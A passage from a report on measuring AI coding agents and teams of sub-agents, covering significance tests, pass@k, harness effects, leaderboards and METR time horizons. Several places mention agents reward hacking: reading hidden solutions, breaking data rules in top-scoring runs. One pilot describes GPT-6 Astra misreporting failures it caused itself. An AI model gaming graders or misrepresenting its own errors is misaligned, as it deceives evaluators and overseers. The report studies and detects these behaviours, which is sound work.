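|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibe Code Bench, GPT-6 Sol, medium effort | 50 | 18 | 275 | 7.0 points |
| Vibe Code Bench, GPT-6 Sol, maximum effort | 50 | 11 | 105 | 4.3 |
| Vibe Code Bench, Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 50 | 10 | 90 | 4.0 |
| Vibe Code Bench, Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50 | 17 | 255 | 6.8 |
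| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 12 | 125 | 6.1 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 | 15 | 200 | 7.9 |

None of these experiments had an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gain. Small experiments also exaggerate the gains they do detect. With 50 applications and a standard deviation of 18 points, a measured gain has to exceed about 5 points to be significant. If the true gain were 3 points, the experiment would detect it only about 22% of the time, and every significant result would overstate the gain.

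### More tasks or more runs

Even ProgramBench has only 200 tasks, so an evaluator may run out before reaching 275. Repeated runs can make up for part of the shortage. The size of that part depends on how the variance of 17.8², or about 316, splits between the two sources of chance. Vals AI ran each setup only once, so the split can't be calculated from its data.

If half of the variance is rerun noise, four runs per arm would cut the total variance from 316 to 158 + 158 / 4 = 197.5, and the number of tasks needed from 275 to about 172. But that would take 1,376 runs instead of 550, so it is more efficient to add new tasks than to repeat old ones, as long as new tasks are available. Vibe Code Bench has only 100 applications. Running each one four times per arm would make a gain of 3.9 points detectable, but even unlimited runs would not make a gain of less than 3.5 points detectable.

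*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* has the largest design among the team comparisons. It ran its main setups three times on all 200 ProgramBench tasks and computed its intervals from paired differences between tasks. It puts its Commit0 results in an appendix, partly because 16 tasks give too little statistical power.

When comparing agents on one fixed set of tasks, the only noise that matters is the variation between reruns. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs of the whole benchmark, detecting a 2-point difference takes about nine runs per agent and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. That many runs on their 500 tasks would not show whether the better agent would also win on 500 others. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of evolving web applications, states the same limit for its own error figures,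 which come from three repeats and do not include the uncertainty from its choice of 32 applications.

The sample size is the number of tasks, not the number of hidden tests. Thirty ProgramBench tasks may have more than 20,000 tests between them, but the tests of one program tend to fail together, so the sample size is still 30. Repeated runs of one task don't increase it either. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for related observations, and found that they were up to three times as large as the ordinary ones on real benchmarks.

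### Testing scores and passes

For scores such as the share of tests passed, the usual choice is a paired t-test, which divides the average gain by its standard error. For GPT-6 Sol's medium-effort team, that is 7.3 / 2.51, or about 2.9. If the team made no difference, a result at least this far from zero would occur about 0.5% of the time (p = 0.005). The other three comparisons have p-values from 0.16 to 0.81, but those teams could still differ from the single agents. The interval for Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, for example, runs from −1.4 to +8.3 points.

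A few extreme tasks can make a t-test miss a small but regular gain. With GPT-6.1 Sol on ProgramBench, the confidence interval computed from the per-task scores runs from about −1 to +11 points, so the average gain is not significant. But the team scored higher on 22 tasks, lower on 4 and the same on 3. A sign test ignores the size of each difference and gives the probability that 26 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly, which is about 1 in 1,900. The team very probably tends to score higher, but the extreme result on one task, hush, makes the size of the average gain too uncertain to estimate well. An evaluator should choose the test before seeing the results, because trying several and keeping one that gives a significant answer makes false positives more likely.

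McNemar's test applies the same idea to tasks that an agent either passes or fails. It uses only the tasks on which the two setups got different results. If b is the number that only the team solved and c the number that only the single agent solved, the exact test calculates how often b + c fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as b and c.

| Case from Li and colleagues | Only the team | Only the single agent | p |
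|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, SWE-bench Verified | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Claude Code, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 29 | 0.00004 |
| Claude Code, LoopsBench | 4 | 0 | 0.125 |

Claude Code's loss on bug fixes is almost certainly real. Its gain on LoopsBench could be luck, since four coin tosses all land on the same side one time in eight. To reach p below 0.05, the team would have needed at least six tasks in its favour and none against it.

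### When there are many comparisons

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference. With four independent comparisons, as many as Vals AI made, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. With 15, one for each combination of product and benchmark in the study by Li and colleagues, the chance is 54%.

Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5%. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The smallest p-value from Vals AI, 0.005, is below 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125, so that gain remains significant. The next, 0.16, is above 0.05 / 3 ≈ 0.017, so neither it nor the remaining two results are significant.

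Li and colleagues combined the benchmarks, ran McNemar's test once per product and applied Holm's correction to the three results. The corrected p-values are about 0.0000005 for Claude Code's decline, 0.013 for Kimi Code's and 0.23 for Codex's gain. Combining the benchmarks keeps the number of tests small but hides the differences between benchmarks.

The correction has to include every comparison the evaluator ran, so *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, applies it to all pairs of models, not just those the user wants to report. The library also offers the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the significant results. This is reasonable for an exploratory study that will retest its most promising findings.

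### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated runs can also show how consistent an agent is. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds. A stricter measure, often written pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If c of m runs succeeded on a task, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose an agent solves a task in 4 of 10 runs. Of the 120 ways to choose three of those runs, 20 contain no success and 4 contain only successes, so pass@3 is 83% and pass^3 is 3%. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks.

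In one configuration that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the average pass rate was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%. If the agent had a 34.4% chance of solving each task on any run, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 under 1%. The real figures are closer together because the agent solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

Models can rank differently on pass@k, the share of tasks solved in at least one of k runs, and pass^k, the share solved in all k. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi K3 solved the most tasks at least once (93.9%) but solved only 17.6% all 20 times. Claude Opus 5 solved the most tasks all 20 times (47.5%). *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports a similar gap for coding agents, whose pass^3 scores are typically one-third to one-half of their pass@3 scores. A high pass@k shows that a model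 can find a solution, but it neither predicts nor limits what the model could do after further training, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out.

The same arithmetic applies inside a team. If five sub-agents each write a necessary part and each has a 90% chance of getting it right, all five parts are right only 59% of the time unless the lead agent fixes the failures. If all five attempt the same part, one correct attempt is enough, as long as the lead agent can identify it.

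### Several independent runs as a baseline

Some teams win by trying alternatives, as the Codex team did on Halite. A user could also get several attempts by running a single agent several times. If a team costs three times as much as a single agent, evaluators should therefore compare it with three independent single-agent runs as well as with one.

Pass@3 is not the right score for that baseline, because it assumes that someone always recognises a successful run. Choosing among the three at random gives the same expected success rate as running the agent once. Let r be the chance of choosing a successful run when there is at least one. The success rate is then

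r × pass@k

and choosing beats a single run only if r is greater than the average pass rate divided by pass@k. For the configuration with a pass rate of 34.4% and a pass@5 of 52.9%, r has to exceed 65%.

Lyu and colleagues write that an agent building a repository has no verifier to select the best attempt. That is true of NL2Repo, but on ProgramBench a selector could run each candidate and the reference program on the same new inputs and keep the closest match. This would be imperfect, since a program can match on every input tried and still lack whole features.

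The flight-delay experiment shows that choosing the best of several attempts can work when there is a good measure to choose by. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka picked the best of three attempts by their scores on data the agents could see, then tested the chosen program on data hidden from the agents. Selection improved accuracy by about three quarters of the typical difference between identical runs. Three attempts were enough to get a better program but far too few to show which agent was better.

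Choosing the highest score also favours cheating. In that experiment, 10 of 312 runs broke the rules on how to use the data, including the seven that scored highest. The researchers had to reject those 10 runs before choosing the best remaining one.

In a coding evaluation, the selector that chooses among independent runs should have access only to information the team's lead agent could access, and its cost should count towards the budget. If three independent runs and a selector do as well as the team for the same money, the team's advantage comes from having more attempts rather than from dividing the work.

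## Comparing scores of different models

An evaluator who compares a team with a single agent can keep everything else the same, but published scores of two different models usually come from different setups, and the setup can affect the score more than the model does. In the Vals AI experiment with 50 web applications, Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than GPT-6 Sol in all four setups, but its lead varied with the setup.

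| Setup for both models | Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Single agent, medium effort | 13.9 points |
| Team, medium effort | 6.3 |
| Team, maximum effort | 2.8 |
| Single agent, maximum effort | 0.8 |

Each developer defines its own effort settings, so "medium effort" doesn't mean the same thing for both models. At medium effort, a single Opus 5.5 agent cost more than three times as much as a single GPT-6 Sol agent, and it led by 13.9 points. Its lead fell to 2.5 points against GPT-6 Sol at maximum effort, which is a closer match in cost.

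A score reflects the combination of model, harness, effort setting and budget. The budget alone can determine the result, as the 40-minute limit probably did for Claude Opus 5 on ProgramBench.

### How far a change of harness moves a score

Terminal-Bench's leaderboard lists some models in many different harnesses. Gorinova and colleagues collected nine entries for Claude Opus 4.6, with success rates from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in ForgeCode, a harness from an outside company. Where the leaderboard gives margins of error, they are at most 2.9 points. Terminus 2, the harness from Terminal-Bench's own developers, reached 62.9%.

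Claude Code came last of the nine, which is odd because Anthropic makes both the product and the model. This is possibly because a general product has to suit many kinds of work, while an outside company can tune its harness to a single benchmark. The entries don't list effort settings or costs, so part of the 22-point range may come from some harnesses using more tokens. Gorinova and colleagues work for Tessl, which has built its own harness, so they have some interest in showing that harnesses matter.

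The other figures they cite are smaller. Moving Claude Opus 4.5 between a standard harness and a custom one changed its score on SWE-bench Verified by 4 to 10 points. The company AI21 analysed more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs and found that container resources and random seeds affect the pass rate even when the model and harness stay the same. Container resources may matter more for teams of agents, because 20 sub-agents running test suites in one container compete for its processors and memory.

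Readers can't correct for a harness by subtracting a fixed number of points, because its effect depends on the model. Gorinova and colleagues cite work by Fan and colleagues, who found that the same harness made three to seven times better use of a token budget with some models than with others.

### A common harness or each model's own

Evaluators can run every model in one common harness, or run each model in its developer's own product. A simple formula shows what each choice measures. Let the score of model m in harness h be

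s(m, h) = μ + a_m + b_h + c_mh

where μ is the overall average, a_m is the model's general strength, b_h is the harness's general quality, and c_mh is how well the two fit together. In a common harness h, the difference between models A and B is

(a_A − a_B) + (c_Ah − c_Bh)

The quality of the harness cancels out, but the fit doesn't. A model trained to start sub-agents in batches may do badly in a harness that starts them one at a time. If each model runs in its own harness, h_A or h_B, the difference is

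(a_A − a_B) + (b_hA − b_hB) + (c_A,hA − c_B,hB)

When each model runs in the harness its developer intended, its score reflects both the model and the harness. That is useful for choosing between Codex and Claude Code, but it doesn't show which model is better at delegating.

Running both models in both harnesses gives more information. Suppose the scores are as follows.

| | Harness A | Harness B |
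|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 60% |
| Model B | 62% | 68% |

Model A leads by 8 points in harness A, and model B leads by 8 points in harness B. When each model runs in its own harness, model A leads by 2 points. The models' average scores across the two harnesses are equal. An evaluator who ran only one of these comparisons could publish a ranking, and readers couldn't tell from it that the result depends on the harness. Testing both models in both harnesses takes twice as many runs as a single comparison, and four times as many if each model-harness pair needs a score with and without sub-agents.

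METR used to run most models in a single harness of its own, with slight changes for two OpenAI models, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it now tries each model on a small development set first, chooses a suitable harness (which may be Claude Code or Codex), and fixes any spurious failures. It then runs the model on a larger, separate set of tasks. The separation matters because trying several harnesses on the final tasks and publishing the best score would reward luck.

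One compromise is to use the same harness for every model but keep each developer's native tools. OpenAI did this for a safety comparison in *GPT-6 Astra*, which measured how often models caused unintended harm while operating a computer. OpenAI built a generic harness on the computer-use tools in its own and Anthropic's APIs, and left out the protections that its products normally add. Astra did even better with those protections on, so the product and the bare model score differently here too. An equivalent test of delegation would use the same task prompt, limits and file system for every model, and let each one start sub-agents with its developer's native tools.

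### What developers hold constant

Developers have the best access to their own models, and a comparison from one developer can hold many variables constant. For example, Anthropic's ProgramBench curves for Opus 5 compare a single agent with two kinds of team, all running the same configuration of the model. The curves are good evidence of how team structure affects Opus 5, but much weaker evidence of whether it gains more from a team than a model from OpenAI or Moonshot would.

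Scores are hard to compare partly because the three developers measure time differently. Anthropic calculates it from tokens and tool times, Moonshot counts critical steps in its Kimi K2.5 report, and OpenAI uses latency simulations for its results on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

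Reporting the score and time together is good practice because it lets readers see that Astra was both better and faster. But 40 simulated minutes, 40 minutes calculated from tokens and 40 minutes on a clock may allow quite different amounts of work. To compare team scores across developers, readers would need the raw token counts and tool times for every agent, or an independent evaluator who runs all the models the same way.

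### How the Coding Agent Index works

Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, an independent leaderboard, compares 65 setups. Its main score, version 2.1 of the Coding Agent Index, combines three benchmarks.

| Component | Kind of work | Tasks | Points in the index for one solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | Software engineering | 132 | 0.25 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Work in a command line | 66 | 0.51 |
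| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | Technical questions and answers | 124 | 0.27 |

Each setup attempts every task three times, for a total of 966 attempts. The score on a benchmark is the mean over all attempts, so solving a task once in three tries earns a third of the credit. The index is then the plain average of the three benchmark scores:

Index = (FrontierCode + Terminal-Bench + SWE-Atlas) / 3

Because the index weights the benchmarks equally, tasks from different benchmarks have different weights, as the last column shows. Equal weighting also dilutes any gain from delegation. If sub-agents raised a setup's FrontierCode score by 9 points and left the other two scores unchanged, the index would rise by 3. A third of the index comes from answering questions, where sub-agents could help search the code but would have no program to assemble. Artificial Analysis recommends reading the index alongside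 the separate benchmark scores.

Next to the index, the site reports cost and time per task. The cost is calculated from current pay-per-token prices, including discounts for cached input. According to the site, the share of input served from the cache varies with how a provider routes requests. This could substantially affect the reported cost of teams, since cached input made up most of their extra cost in the Vals AI experiment. The time includes only the agent's run, not starting the environment or grading the result.

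The site also reports two kinds of attempt that don't reflect the model's ordinary work. The first is a safety refusal, which either ends the attempt or passes it to a fallback model, such as Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. If the fallback finishes the task, part of the original model's score reflects the fallback's work. The second is reward hacking, which scores zero even if the attempt would otherwise have passed. On FrontierCode, a rule-based scanner and a language model check for forbidden access to the solution. If a setup passes 65% of its attempts but 5 of those points come from reading the solution, it scores 60% here and would score 65% on a leaderboard without these checks.

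It matters just as much whether sub-agents were available in each row. With default settings, a leaderboard could compare a single agent in Codex with an agent in Claude Code that can start sub-agents. To use the index as evidence about delegation, a reader needs to know that setting for each row and the share of attempts in which sub-agents started.

### Two leading models on several measures

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led most comparisons, but which came first depended on the test. The table also includes their immediate predecessors, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

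| Measure | OpenAI's model | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, predecessors | 166 | 164 |
| Same index, software engineering only, predecessors | 164 | 167 |
| Epoch AI's work tasks, October, predecessors | 65% | 65% |
| Epoch AI's work tasks, November | 65% | 82% |
| GDPx, November | 19.3% | 16.4% |

The first two rows come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. GPT-6 Astra led the index overall, helped by a record score of 170 in mathematics, but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. An evaluator who used the overall score to choose a lead model for coding would have picked the wrong one.

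Epoch AI also tests models on tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) score a model's output by the share of rubric items it meets. They would apply the same rubric to a human employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a 17-point gap between two models that roughly tie on the index. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

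The gap is a good reason not to infer ability at real work from an index. It is weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at real work in general, because it comes from one organisation's hand-graded tasks, and the two predecessors had tied on such tasks a month earlier. The task set also changes. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing tasks that models have mastered lowers later scores, so a score of 65% can reflect different levels of ability in different months.

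When a model scores 65%, a person may still have more than 35% of the work left. Hong and colleagues point out that every one of these outputs would have needed revision or been rejected, and that models may be meeting the easier rubric items. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the tested models. A lead agent could misread its sub-agents' failures in the same way, and a benchmark of small bug fixes would probably not reveal this weakness.

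GDPx reverses the order again. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 2.9 points, or about six tasks if every task counts equally. Kan and colleagues also publish a second ranking that leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where safety filters can stop a model from attempting a task, and that gives partial credit in law and finance. They consider both rankings defensible. The first suits a buyer who will face the same refusals, and the second comes closer to measuring ability. Kan and colleagues rate GPT-6.2 Astra poorly at software engineering despite its overall lead.

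### How METR calculates a time horizon

Percentage scores from different benchmarks have no common unit. METR's time horizon is meant to provide one by expressing an agent's ability as the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent itself works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

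The calculation starts with how long each task takes a human. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.

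After choosing a harness, the evaluators run the agent six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all. Language models and keyword searches flag possible reward hacking, and several people review the flagged runs. The evaluators also check whether the agent had enough tokens. They then fit a curve for the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

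Here h is the 50% time horizon, because P equals one half when t = h, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and β is 0.7, the agent succeeds on about 33% of 16-hour tasks. Its success rate reaches 80% when tasks are ln(4) / 0.7 ≈ 2 doublings shorter than h, so its 80% time horizon is roughly 2 hours.

The curve averages over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user therefore can't predict from its time horizon whether it will succeed on a particular two-hour task.

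### The November 2026 results and their uncertainty

By May 2026, METR was warning that its task suite couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase per year.

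The new suite also includes work that no program can grade, and models did worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Dividing a large program sensibly also takes judgement, so the 27-hour figure may overstate how well a model would plan a project of that length.

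Individual time horizons are much less certain than the trend. In January, METR (2026) estimated that they are usually uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction, and by more for the best models. It added that whether a model beats the previous best by 10% or 20% matters little. At the current pace, time horizons double every 3.6 months, so they can't reliably rank two models released within about three months of each other.

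The human times are one source of error. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) states that people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in that version of the suite. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of the data, found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would move time horizons by a factor of 2.3. Taking failed human attempts into account would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models alike leaves the trend almost unchanged.

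Changing the tasks can also change a model's score. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and replaced the software that runs them, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes and its estimate for an early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, though the models hadn't changed. To isolate the effect of the software, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both Vivaria, its old system, and Inspect, the new one.

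| Model | Time horizon in Vivaria | Time horizon in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 1.3 times o3's in Vivaria and 2.1 times in Inspect. Some of that change is noise, since only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different task scores in the two systems. On the new tasks, switching systems barely changed the results of the three models that METR tested in both. Even so, two time horizons are comparable only if they come from the same task suite and similar software.

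Equal ratios may not represent equal progress either. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian (2026) replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for models. Increasing a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

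### What a time horizon may miss about teams

METR's description of its method, which predates the November results, doesn't state whether agents could start sub-agents. The possible harnesses it lists include Claude Code and Codex, which can both delegate, and ReAct, a plain loop of reasoning and actions. A reader therefore can't tell whether a model's METR time horizon is a single-agent or a team result without checking the settings for that model.

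The choice of tasks probably matters more than the harness. METR requires that a task can't be trivially split into independent pieces, so it counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its example of a task that meets the requirement is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. The requirement is sensible for measuring how long an agent can sustain a single line of work, but it selects against tasks on which a team would have an advantage.

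Much large software lies between these extremes. The 22 subcommands of seqtk share a file reader and a build script, but most of the work of rebuilding them can be done in parallel. Such a program might take a person weeks, while the hardest part that can't be split up might take a day. A model with a time horizon of one day could then finish the whole program if it divided the work well. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a 2026 essay by a member of METR's staff, notes that agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months and is more than a naive reading of the agents' time horizons suggested. The essay attributes this partly to the projects being well specified, so it isn't direct evidence that teams were the reason.

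METR could test this by running the same suite with and without sub-agents, but a typical gain would be hard to detect. With β at 0.7, as in the earlier example, raising success from 50% to 55% on tasks of a given length lengthens the time horizon by only 22%. Five points is about the largest average gain that Lyu and colleagues found on randomly drawn tasks, and METR considers a 20% difference too small to care about. Adding large tasks with separable parts, and scoring those tasks separately from the rest, would give a team of agents more chance to show an advantage.

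### What a score must state

Gorinova and colleagues recommend that every leaderboard entry state the model, the harness version, the dataset version and an environment fingerprint that changes whenever the environment's contents change. They also ask for at least one extra run that keeps the model the same and changes something else. For systems that can delegate, the obvious change is to switch off the sub-agents. The list below gives the other details needed to compare two scores from such systems.

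| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, and any fallback model with the share of runs it finished |
| Harness | Its name, version and maker, and how the evaluator chose it |
| Sub-agents | Off, allowed or required; their model; the maximum number and layers; the share of runs that started any |
| Prompt | The full text, including any sentence about delegating or checking work |
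| Effort | The setting for the lead agent and for the sub-agents |
| Limits | Minutes, tokens or money; whether sub-agents count towards them; the share of runs that reached them |
| Environment | Its fingerprint, processors, memory and internet access |
| Tasks | The benchmark version, how the evaluator drew the sample, and any tasks left out |
| Grading | Task or test pass rate, the grader, and how refusals and reward hacking count |
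| Repetition | Runs per task, how they combine into one score, and the confidence interval |
| Cost and time | Tokens and prices for all agents, and whether the time is clocked, calculated or simulated |
| Baseline | The same model's single-agent score with every other item unchanged |
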